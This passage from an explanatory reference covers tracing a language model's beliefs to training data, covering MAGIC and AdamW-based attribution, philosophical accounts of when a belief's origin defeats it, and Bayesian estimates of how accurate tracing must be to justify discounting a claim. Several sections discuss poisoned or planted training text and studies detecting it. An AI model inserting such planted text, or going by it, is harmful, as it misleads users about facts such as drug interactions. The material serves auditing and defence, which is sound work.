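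$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_s H_s)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_s$ is the step size and $H_s$ is the Hessian at step $s$. The product in brackets shows how later training preserves or reduces the original change.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter starts at 0 and trains on the numbers 11, 3 and 5, with squared-error loss as before and a step size of 0.5. The parameter moves to 5.5, then 4.25, then 4.625. Without the step on 11, it would finish at 3.25. The step on 11 moved the parameter by 5.5, but each later step halved that difference, leaving 1.375, and TracIn would not account for this halving.

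Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the effect by differentiating through the entire training run. They give each example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is deleted. If $f(w)$ is the query loss after training with these weights, MAGIC predicts

$$f(w)\approx f(1,\dots,1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}(w_i-1).$$

The derivatives are exact, but the prediction still assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as the weights change.

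Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random sets of 1 per cent of the training data and retraining. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

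Ilyas and Engstrom got these results by keeping the starting parameters and data order the same in every run, so the predictions describe one particular model. With a different order, the results would also vary by chance, though they suggest averaging over several runs to estimate the typical effect. An outside auditor with only the finished model could not use MAGIC.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the derivatives. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. A developer can often replace one with a smooth version, but that doesn't help trace a model already trained with the standard procedure.

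Removing the sources of a belief is also very different from removing a random 1 per cent of the data. If several sources are each enough to produce the belief, adding up their separate effects can't predict what happens when all of them are removed. The published correlations measure loss on test examples, so they don't show whether MAGIC can predict when a model will stop asserting a claim.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the errors in a more approximate method of this kind. They found that one major source was a mismatch between the formula and the training algorithm. Existing formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain steps against the gradient. Most modern models use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter and carries over information from earlier steps. The researchers derived a formula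 for AdamW and compared its estimates with the results of retraining without one example at one step:

| Model | Step size | Rank correlation, SGD formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The right formula helped in every case, but accuracy still depended heavily on the step size. Larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run, so estimates were less accurate for examples that the model saw earlier. These tests measured loss rather than factual belief, but the same problem could make it especially hard to trace a fact that a model learned early in a long pretraining run.

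Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the size of the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. A developer could use such estimates to decide which traces to check by retraining before deleting or rewriting anything.

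## When a belief's origin is a reason to doubt it

Suppose a model claims that two common medicines, A and B, are dangerous to take together. An auditor with a perfect trace finds that the model would not make this claim if it hadn't trained on one post in an online health forum. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a discovery is a reason to doubt a belief. They were writing about people, but most of their arguments also apply to someone deciding whether to trust a model.

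### The genetic fallacy and undercutting defeat

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim just because of where it came from. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, anyone who rejects those views would still have to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave. Similarly, A and B may be dangerous together regardless of who wrote the post.

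A belief's origin can take away the reason for holding it. Someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin may happen to be right. But Kahane argues that once she realises the coin is her only reason, she can't justifiably keep the belief.

The philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater explains why this isn't a fallacy. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think its grounds don't support it. If a wall looks red, a receipt for white paint rebuts the belief that it is red, while the discovery of a red lamp shining on it undercuts that belief. A clinical trial that found A and B safe together would rebut the model's claim. Evidence that forum members invent their warnings would undercut it, and the auditor should then be as confident in the claim as the other evidence justifies. Undercutting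 the claim would not be a reason to tell a patient that the combination is safe.

Knowing that a forum is usually wrong doesn't settle which kind of defeater the auditor has. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of medicines are dangerous, so that any one pair has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before the auditor reads the forum. A warning changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after the warning}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{safe})}.$$

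The table shows three invented forums.

| Forum | Warnings about the 100 dangerous pairs | Warnings about the 900 safe pairs | Chance that a pair is dangerous, given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Overcautious | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Misleading | 2 | 198 | 1% |

Most warnings in all three forums are false. The random forum warns about dangerous and safe pairs equally often, so its warnings are not evidence either way, and its record is a pure undercutting defeater. The overcautious forum's warnings are still some evidence of danger, though far too weak to support a confident claim. A warning from the misleading forum is evidence that the pair is safe.

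### Reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argues that whether a belief is justified depends on what causes or sustains it. He examines several principles that ignore a belief's causes and finds that each could count a belief with an absurd cause as justified. In one example, a fraudulent logic teacher tells Humperdink that any statement joining at least 40 alternatives with "or" is very probably true. Humperdink applies this rule to a statement that includes the alternative "I exist". The statement must be true if he believes it, but he hasn't noticed this and believes it only because of the worthless rule.

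His theory, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a reliable process as one that produces a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable or be able to give reasons for the belief. This makes the theory easy to extend to a model, which usually can't report where it learned a claim.

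The overcautious forum is unreliable by this standard, even though its warnings carry information. An auditor therefore needs more than a label of "reliable" or "unreliable" to decide how far to discount a belief.

### Does a bad history require giving up the belief?

A debunking argument uses the causes of a belief to show that it is unjustified. Kahane gives it two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth. If both are true, the belief is unjustified.

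Every belief has some causes that are unconnected to the truth, so finding one isn't enough to establish the causal premise. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have developed relativity, but this doesn't discredit the theory. The premise holds only if the off-track process leaves no role for a process that tracks the truth. A perfect trace can establish the causal premise for the claim about A and B, but the auditor also needs evidence about the forum to establish the epistemic premise.

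White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, notes that a cause of a belief can also be a good ground for it. In his example, he believes his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers the baby's name is Owen, and naming that cause supports the belief. According to Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, White thinks learning about an irrelevant cause is worrying only because of something else that comes with it, such as disagreement.

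Their main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a certain philosophical distinction and Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. White thinks Cohen should worry because intelligent people disagree with him, or would if they had studied at Harvard. The equivalent for a language model would be a second model, trained on different web pages, that denies that A and B interact.

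Vavova replies that a bad influence can exist without disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same belief, the lack of dissent would not make that belief any safer. She proposes that people should revise their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief in question or on the original arguments for it.

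She illustrates this with an experiment in which half the participants watch a video with hidden images that make them misread some data about pet therapy. All the participants form an opinion, then learn about the images but not which group they were in. A participant can't argue that she must have been in the unaffected group because pet therapy clearly works, since that assumes what is in doubt. The 50 per cent chance that she misread the data is a reason to be less confident. Under this principle, a bare possibility of error, such as being a brain in a vat, is not enough to require this.

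A stricter principle would require people to lower their confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. White rejects this principle because nobody can confirm the reliability of all their thinking without using some of it, so the principle leads to general scepticism. Vavova agrees that it is too strong, but argues that her weaker principle does not lead to general scepticism.

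The two principles give different answers if the auditor knows nothing about the forum. Under Vavova's principle, the trace then gives no reason to revise the belief, and Kahane's argument lacks its epistemic premise. The strict principle would require doubt. It seems sensible to apply it to a medical claim from an anonymous post, because the auditor can check the claim in a drug reference. Scepticism follows only if the auditor applies the strict principle to every source at once.

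Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that in some "gray cases", learning what caused a belief is a good reason to worry about it but not to give it up, and that this worry can still be a practical reason to act. If a model's belief traces back to an unknown forum, the obvious action is to check the claim before anyone relies on it.

### Four versions of the forum case

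**The forum is usually wrong.** If the claim came from the random forum, all the positions support doubting it, but for different reasons. For a reliabilist, the belief was unjustified before anyone looked into it. Both of Kahane's premises hold, and the forum's record gives the auditor the independent reason that Vavova requires. White could also accept the doubt, as long as it rests on that record and not just on the belief having a cause.

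If another model's claim that A and B are safe together comes from a post in the same forum, it deserves just as much doubt as the opposite claim. Kahane warns that someone who debunks an opponent's belief should first check that a similar influence didn't shape their own. An auditor who traces only the claims they already dislike will miss such cases.

If the model also learned the claim from a reliable textbook, the belief is overdetermined and no longer depends on the forum post. Goldman counts causes that help overdetermine a belief among its sustaining causes, so the textbook can help justify the belief. Kahane's argument also fails, because the forum's influence no longer rules out a role for a process that tracks the truth.

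If the textbook was not in the training data, it can't justify the model's belief on a reliabilist view. But a user who reads the textbook now has a good reason to believe the claim, whatever the model learned from. Kahane likewise distinguishes a belief that is justified from one that could be justified. This is the clearest case in which an auditor should distrust how the model came to believe a claim and still accept the claim.

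Suppose the forum post copied the textbook. The trace to the post is correct but stops one step too early. If the copy is accurate, the belief originally came from a reliable source, so the forum's poor record is little reason to doubt the post. The auditor should count the post and the textbook as one source.

The positions differ if the auditor doesn't know about the copying. A simple reliabilist would say that the model's belief is justified. Under Vavova's principle, the auditor should doubt it, because the forum's record is good independent evidence of error, even though it is misleading here. Vavova accepts this kind of result in another example, where a layperson should defer to expert palaeontologists about a dinosaur's size even if the layperson happens to be right. Goldman's full theory is closer to hers, because justification also depends on whether other reliable ways of thinking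 would have led the believer to drop the belief. Once the auditor learns about the copying, the reason for doubt mostly disappears.

**Someone planted the text.** Learning that an attacker wrote the post to change what models say is like learning that a hypnotist caused a belief. In Vavova's example, someone who learns they were hypnotised into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even without direct evidence about Maine. All the positions can support some doubt here, and a good record for the website wouldn't remove that doubt, since the attacker didn't follow the site's usual process.

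Planting a claim doesn't make it false. The maker of a rival medicine might plant a true warning about A and B to increase its own sales. To treat the planted text as a rebutting defeater, the auditor would need evidence that this attacker tends to plant falsehoods. Without that evidence, the auditor should not treat the text as evidence for or against the claim.

### Choosing the record that counts

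Every version of the example assumes that the forum has one level of reliability. In practice, a post belongs to many groups, and each can have a different record of accuracy. Statisticians call the choice among these groups the reference-class problem, and philosophers call the corresponding difficulty for reliabilism the generality problem. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) explains that nobody can assess a belief by the process that produced it without first identifying that process.

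Suppose that 60 per cent of the overcautious forum's medical posts are right, but only 25 per cent of its warnings about interactions. A pharmacist wrote this post, and 9 of the 10 warnings of hers that the auditor has checked were right. Judging the post by its website, topic or author therefore leads to very different levels of trust. A broad group such as "web text" hides these differences. A group containing only this post is no help either, because the auditor would have to know whether the claim is true to work out how reliable the group is.

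One practical solution is to combine a broad record with a narrower one. If the auditor counts the forum's record on interactions as eight checked warnings, two of them right, adding the pharmacist's record gives 11 right out of 18, or 61 per cent. The choice of eight is a judgement, and the number should be smaller if the forum's authors vary a lot in accuracy. The auditor should also choose the groups before seeing which answer they support, and leave the disputed claim out of the record, because otherwise the evaluation would not be independent in Vavova's sense.

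The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes a process's global reliability, which is its reliability across many uses, from its local reliability, which is its reliability in situations linked to the one in question. A forum's record measures global reliability. If the pharmacist copied her warning from a textbook and would not have posted it otherwise, her post may be locally reliable even if the forum's record is terrible.

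The auditor also has to decide whether to judge a belief by the reliability of the forum or of the whole training process. A model may learn less from a forum that other documents contradict, so its beliefs could be more accurate than its sources. Suppose the model repeats only 60 of the overcautious forum's 240 warnings, and 45 of those 60 are true. The warnings it repeats are then right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the forum as a whole, so judging the model by the forum alone would be too harsh.

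The model's accuracy on all questions about medicines could overstate the reliability of its claim about A and B, because most of its other answers may rest on better sources. Many of the 45 true warnings may also have survived because textbooks support them. If the claim about A and B depends on one post, it had no such support, and perhaps nothing contradicted it either. The best comparison is with other claims the model learned from single forum posts. Experiments with reliability tags by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that even where training does weigh sources, it may favour agreement over truth.

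### Users who discount a model and models that discount themselves

A user can discount a model's claim without deciding whether a model can have justified beliefs. The user treats the model as an instrument, like a thermometer that gives bad readings in the cold. The user can check the forum's record and a drug reference without relying on the model.

A model that discounts its own claim has to judge its reliability with parameters that came from the same training. People face a similar problem, since we often have to judge our own performance, as Christensen (2018) argues in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*. In one of his examples, someone who rates a female candidate's qualifications slightly lower might need to ask whether bias affected the rating. A model asked whether the forum is trustworthy could answer from what forum members wrote about themselves. That answer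 would fail Vavova's test of independence if it relied on the material in doubt.

Giving the model outside information, such as the trace and the forum's checked record, would make its judgment more independent. But this might not change its answers enough. When Slocum and colleagues warned models about a planted falsehood, the models hardly lowered their belief in it. For now, a user or a separate program is probably better placed to apply the discount.

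If a model does learn to discount unreliable sources itself, the user needs to know. Suppose it gives a 25 per cent chance that A and B are dangerous together, having already allowed for the overcautious forum's record. A user who sees the trace and lowers that figure again would be counting the same evidence twice.

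## How accurate attribution must be to justify a discount

The claim about medicines A and B came with a perfect trace, which no existing method provides. A real method sometimes misses the forum post, and sometimes attributes a claim to the forum when the model learned it elsewhere. How far a trace should lower an auditor's confidence depends on how often the method makes each mistake and on how many of the model's beliefs rest on bad sources.

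The calculation below is this reference's own model, not a published result, and its inputs are illustrative.

### From a flag to a level of confidence

Suppose an auditor keeps a list of unreliable publishers and flags a belief whenever the trace leads to one of them. The calculation needs five numbers:

- $b$ is the share of the model's beliefs that depend on an unreliable source, meaning that the model would not hold them without that source or group of sources.
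- $s$ is the detection rate, the share of those beliefs that the method flags.
- $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of all other beliefs that the method flags anyway.
- $u$ is the share of beliefs depending on an unreliable source that are true.
- $g$ is the share of all other beliefs that are true.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged belief really depends on an unreliable source is

$$q=\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f},$$

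and the auditor's confidence in a flagged belief should be

$$qu+(1-q)g.$$

Suppose 2% of beliefs depend on an unreliable source ($b=0.02$), and the method flags half of these ($s=0.5$) and 5% of the rest ($f=0.05$). Suppose also that confidence should be $u=0.4$ in a belief that depends on an unreliable source and $g=0.95$ in any other. Out of 1,000 beliefs, 20 depend on an unreliable source, and the method flags 10 of them along with 49 of the other 980. Only 10 of the 59 flags are right, so $q$ is about 0.17. A flag should therefore lower confidence in a belief from 0.94 to 0.86. An auditor who assumed the flag was right would lower it to 0.4.

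If the auditor withheld all 59 flagged claims, the model would stop making about 8 false claims and 51 true ones. About 53 false claims would remain, mostly because beliefs from ordinary sources are wrong 5 per cent of the time. The absence of a flag raises the auditor's confidence in a claim only from 0.939 to 0.944.

Reducing false alarms would help more than finding more of the bad sources. With perfect detection and the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate, confidence after a flag would be 0.79. With the original detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would be 0.67.

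### Deriving the cut-off from the costs of error

Whether 0.86 is too low depends on what the claim is for. Let $C_F$ be the cost of asserting a falsehood and $C_T$ the cost of withholding a truth. If the auditor's confidence is $p$, asserting the claim costs $(1-p)C_F$ on average and withholding it costs $pC_T$. Withholding is therefore better when

$$p<c,\qquad\text{where } c=\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_T}.$$

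If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off $c$ is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 means a falsehood does about 2.3 times as much harm as a missing truth, and 0.9 means nine times as much.

Setting the confidence after a flag equal to $c$ and solving for $f$ gives the highest false-alarm rate at which a flag can justify withholding a claim:

$$f_{\max}=\frac{bs}{1-b}\cdot\frac{c-u}{g-c}.$$

The table uses a cut-off of 0.7 and keeps $s=0.5$ and $g=0.95$.

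| Kind of source | $b$ | $u$ | Confidence before a flag | Confidence after a flag, if $f$ is 5% | Highest acceptable $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.2% |
| Poisoned | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 2.8% |
| Unreliable and common | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 15% |

More false alarms are acceptable when the flagged text is poisoned, because a correct flag is then a much stronger reason to doubt the belief. But the base rate $b$ has a much larger effect. Raising it from 2 to 20 per cent makes the acceptable false-alarm rate more than ten times as high.

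A base rate of 2 per cent is also high for poisoning. If one belief in 10,000 depended on planted text, the method could wrongly flag at most 0.014 per cent of the others for its flags to justify a discount. Nobody could run such a method over everything a chatbot says and act on its flags. An auditor does better to start from claims that are already suspicious, where the base rate is higher. CodeTracer does this by starting from code that a user has reported as unsafe.

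The highest acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on the cut-off. In the first row of the table, it is 10 per cent at a cut-off of 0.9 but only 0.23 per cent at 0.5. If the cut-off is below 0.4, even a trace that is certain does not justify withholding the claim, and if the cut-off is above 0.94, the auditor should withhold the claim before tracing anything.

### When a flag also marks a rare fact

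The calculation assumes that a flag is evidence about a belief's truth only because it is evidence about the belief's source. This requires that, among beliefs that don't depend on an unreliable source, flagged ones are true as often as unflagged ones.

This assumption fails for rare facts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues, which found that models answer questions more accurately when the entities involved appear together more often in the training text. A model therefore makes more mistakes about rare facts, whoever published them. If a method also gives more false alarms on rare facts, perhaps because it has few good passages to choose from, it will flag weak beliefs for a reason unrelated to any publisher.

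Suppose all 49 false alarms in the example are on rare facts, which are true only 60 per cent of the time. Confidence after a flag is then 0.57 instead of 0.86, which is below the cut-off of 0.7. It would be sensible to withhold these claims but not to blame the publisher, because most of the drop in confidence comes from the facts being rare. The auditor could have identified rare facts by counting the passages that mention each one.

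The remedy is to do the calculation separately for rare and common facts, with different values of $b$, $u$ and $g$. If rare facts from ordinary sources are true 60 per cent of the time, the auditor's confidence is below 0.7 even before the trace, so a flag doesn't change the decision.

### How overdetermination raises the false-alarm rate

Unreliable publishers also print many true statements. A site full of invented medical warnings may correctly state that aspirin thins the blood, as thousands of other pages do. Flagging the model's belief about aspirin because of that site is a false alarm, since the other pages would be enough to produce the belief.

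Let $r$ be the share of the other beliefs that an unreliable publisher also supports, $h$ the share of these that the method flags, and $f_0$ its false-alarm rate on the rest. Then

$$f=rh+(1-r)f_0.$$

If unreliable publishers repeat a fifth of the other beliefs and the method flags half of those, the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent even if the method never flags anything else. Confidence after a flag is then 0.90. Better matching doesn't solve this problem, because a method that finds more of the matching pages has a higher $h$.

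Beliefs may often be independent of the sentences that a search names as their source. In the retraining experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, more than half of the known facts survived the deletion of their evidence from the training data. Unless most of them survived because the filter missed some of that evidence, a search that named the deleted sentences as the source of each belief would have been wrong more than half the time about what the belief depended on. The experiment deleted evidence from every publisher, and a belief is more likely to survive if the auditor removes only one publisher's pages.

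An auditor can reduce these false alarms by searching the training text for the claim before acting on a flag. If reliable publishers state the claim independently, rather than copying it from the unreliable site, the auditor should drop the flag.

### What the published accuracy figures measure

None of the studies in this field reports a false-alarm rate of the kind the calculation needs. The table shows what they measured instead.

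| Study | What it measured | Result | Why this isn't $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Share of a real fact's labelled examples in the top ten | BM25 61%, TracIn 56% | Every question has labelled sources |
| Chang and colleagues | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | BM25 84.5%, TrackStar 51.5% | Measures support, and covers only correct answers |
| Liu and colleagues | First documents that GPT-4o rated as relevant | 63% | Relevance to the topic isn't dependence |
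| Li and colleagues | Answers with a valid FakeWiki article in the top ten | Trained ranker 52.2% | Every question has a source in the collection |
| Yu and colleagues | Share of an invented function's $N$ documents in the top $N$ | EK-FAC 70% with one document, 45% with 50 | Every question has known sources |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Top-ten sentences that name both entities | 26% for Wikipedia, 35% for Common Corpus | Covers only facts lost after the deletions |
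| Gao and colleagues | Planted files missed, and clean files flagged | 0–3% missed, 25–72 of 80,000 flagged | Every test began with an attack, and the rate counts files, not beliefs |
| NewsGuard | Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | The audit traced nothing to training data |

The results aren't comparable with one another either. Yu and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks differ in training text, question design and task at once. We therefore can't tell why BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

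We can't estimate the false-alarm rate $f$ from recall@k, which counts successes among beliefs that have a known source. The false-alarm rate concerns beliefs that don't depend on the suspect source, and a benchmark in which every question has a right document contains none. We can't estimate it from precision@k either, because that doesn't measure how often the wrong documents would lead an auditor to blame an unreliable publisher.

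The false-alarm rate depends on the rule for turning a list of documents into a flag. Suppose that 5 per cent of the training documents come from unreliable publishers, and that for a belief with no real connection to those documents, each of the top ten has a 5 per cent chance of being one of them. If one such document is enough for a flag, the false-alarm rate is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40 per cent. If the auditor looks only at the top document, the rate is 5 per cent. If the auditor requires at least three of the ten, it is 1.15 per cent, just under the limit of 1.2 per cent. The method's recall@10 is the same in all three cases.

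The stricter rule would miss more beliefs, because one that depends on a single page would rarely produce three suspect documents. If detection fell from 50 to 10 per cent, the acceptable false-alarm rate would fall to 0.24 per cent. Copied pages also tend to appear in the rankings together, so three suspect documents would turn up by accident more often than calculated.

### Measuring the missing number

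An experimenter could measure $f$ by choosing a publisher and training several models with its pages and several without. Any belief that both groups hold doesn't depend on the publisher. The experimenter would then trace those beliefs in a model trained on everything and count how often the method attributes them to the publisher. To be 95 per cent confident that $f$ is at most 1.2 per cent, the experimenter would need about 250 independent cases with no false attributions, and more cases if any occurred.

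Sindlinger and colleagues come closest to such a test. They compared precision@10 between questions whose answers depended on the deleted text and the other questions. They repeated the comparison under stricter definitions of learning, which required each model to prefer the right or wrong answer by a set margin. In almost every version, precision was higher on the questions whose answers depended on the deleted text, though the difference was small for two of the four grammar rules.

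This is encouraging, since rankings unrelated to dependence would show no such difference. But we can't tell from a difference in average precision how often a particular rule would flag a belief. The paper warns that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

### When methods disagree

An auditor's choice of tracing method can change which source they blame. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another, without testing which was right. The methods belong to four families: gradients, the model's internal activations and attention, outside embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then used the methods to score 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 combinations.

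The correlation between full rankings, one measure of agreement, was weak across method families and negligible between gradient and embedding methods. This held across model sizes and developers, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

Two methods might rank a whole collection differently and still agree on which of two documents matters more. To test this, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents for each query. They used the difference between one method's scores for the two documents to predict which one the other method would rank higher. They fitted the prediction on 80 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only for word overlap and embeddings.

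Even these figures may overstate agreement. The fitted prediction can use a negative weight, so it would work just as well if one method ranked the documents in the reverse order of the other, in which case the two methods would lead an auditor to blame documents at opposite ends of the list.

The researchers also read the closest matches for 60 pairs of rankings to see where the differences came from. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates. Three other methods tended to group examples by the kind of response they contained, so refusals of harmful requests sometimes appeared beside statements of a model's knowledge cutoff. Sharing a template or a kind of response does not identify an example as the source of a fact.

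The study is limited for this purpose because most of its data is for training skills such as mathematics and coding, not facts. Nearly all of 1,000 random documents will also be irrelevant to any given query, so low correlation over the whole list may hide better agreement at the top. However, a measure that gives more weight to the top was also low between families.

Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single method. They computed K-FAC and EK-FAC scores in three ways that differ only in how they save memory. The approach used at Anthropic had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other two, yet its precision@10 was at most 6 percentage points below the best. The check used just 16 sentence pairs per grammar rule, but it suggests that two versions of a method can order most of the corpus differently and still have about the same precision in their top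 ten results.

Disagreement between methods would be useful if it meant that their mistakes were independent. Suppose two methods each flag 50 per cent of the beliefs that depend on an unreliable source and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others, and that their results are independent within each group. Both methods would flag the same belief in 25 per cent of the dependent cases but only 0.25 per cent of the others. Confidence in a belief that both methods flagged would be 0.58, low enough to withhold the claim.

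However, overdetermined beliefs are likely to cause false alarms in both methods at once. If 2 per cent of the other beliefs have a prominent but unnecessary page that both methods find, the joint false-alarm rate can't fall below 2 per cent. Confidence after both methods flag a belief would then be about 0.84, hardly lower than after only one does.

An auditor can also misuse disagreement by trying methods until one gives the desired answer. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could do this in bad faith. With four independent methods like those above, at least one would flag 19 per cent of the beliefs that don't depend on an unreliable source. One flag from four methods would lower confidence only to about 0.90. The auditor should therefore choose the method and the flagging rule before tracing the claim, and report every method tried.

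### Graded discounts

A yes-or-no flag discards the strength of the evidence. The 59 flags in the original example might include some with very high scores and others that barely crossed the threshold. Suppose a high score occurs for 20 per cent of beliefs that depend on an unreliable source and 0.2 per cent of the rest, while a moderate score occurs for 30 per cent and 4.8 per cent. The overall detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before, but the two kinds of flag justify very different discounts:

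| Score | Chance that the belief depends on an unreliable source | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| High | 67% | 0.58 |
| Moderate | 11% | 0.89 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the auditor would withhold a claim with a high score and keep one with a moderate score. A chatbot could also state the claim with the moderate score slightly less confidently.

A graded discount requires knowing how often each score occurs in both groups of beliefs, which is harder to measure than a single false-alarm rate. A raw influence score doesn't provide this information. Nobody has shown, for example, what a TrackStar score of 0.3 implies about dependence. A sensible graded discount would also be small when the rates are uncertain, because the auditor would be averaging over good and bad possibilities.

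### Using a flag only to start a check

A flag too weak to justify withholding a claim may still be a good reason to check it. In the original example, 14 per cent of flagged claims are false, compared with 6 per cent of all claims. Someone who checked the 59 flagged claims would find about eight falsehoods, compared with about three or four in 59 claims chosen at random.

Suppose the model will output the claim unless a check shows it is false, and checks are always right. A check is then worth making if it costs less than the probability that the claim is false multiplied by the harm a falsehood would do. This limit is 14.3 per cent of the harm for a flagged claim and 5.6 per cent for an unflagged one. The auditor should check every claim if a check costs less than 5.6 per cent of the harm, and none if it costs more than 14.3 per cent. Flags help the auditor choose what to check only when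 the cost is between these limits.

Li and colleagues designed FakeWiki with human review in mind. They chose recall@10 because a person can inspect ten candidate sources, and they describe their methods as aids to reviewers, not as systems that assign responsibility automatically. When a person checks the sources, a false alarm wastes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't suppress a true claim.

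The reviewer should check the claim itself as well as read the flagged page. Finding the claim on an unreliable site doesn't confirm that the flag was right. The reviewer would see the same page if the belief were overdetermined, meaning that the model would have learned it from other documents anyway.

### Why not check the claim directly?

If the aim is to avoid falsehoods, looking up a claim is usually better than tracing it, because looking it up can catch a falsehood whatever its origin. In the example, only 20 of the 1,000 beliefs depend on unreliable sources, and only 12 of those are false. Even a perfect tracing method would therefore miss 49 of the 61 falsehoods.

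A fact-checking program can also make many more mistakes than tracing and still justify withholding the claims it flags. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of falsehoods, about the rate reported for the knowledge-graph check on medical answers. With the same cut-off of 0.7, it could wrongly flag up to 14 per cent of true claims. The limit for tracing was 1.2 per cent, because a trace is evidence about a claim's source, which is itself only sometimes wrong, rather than about whether the claim is true.

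Direct checking also often requires fewer resources than attribution. Yu and colleagues used about 2,400 GPU-hours for their main set of attribution runs, on collections of at most a few thousand short documents.

Tracing is still useful when nobody can check a claim independently. Suppose a model gives a minor politician's birthplace, and the only pages that mention the birthplace are on one website and its copies. A fact-checker that relied on a web search would find those same pages and confirm the claim without independent evidence. A trace could help show whether the model's answer depends on that website or is a guess based on the politician's name.

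Tracing may also be more useful here. Few publishers cover such a fact, so overdetermination is less of a problem, and a much larger share of beliefs may depend on an unreliable source. If that share were 20 per cent, a flag from the method in the original example would lower confidence from 0.84 to 0.56. Gradient methods may also find a lone source more easily. In Yu and colleagues' tests on invented functions, TRAK did far better when one document stated a fact than when 50 did, although it failed in both cases when distractors were present.

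Claims that nobody can check are often about rare facts, and a model's beliefs about rare facts may be too inaccurate to assert anyway. A trace can change whether the model should assert a claim only if the model is usually right about facts of that kind, a poor source would make this claim doubtful, and the auditor cannot check it independently. The auditor would also have to estimate $u$ and $g$ from similar claims that someone has checked. If there are none, the auditor can still report that the belief appears to depend on one website, without quantifying the discount.
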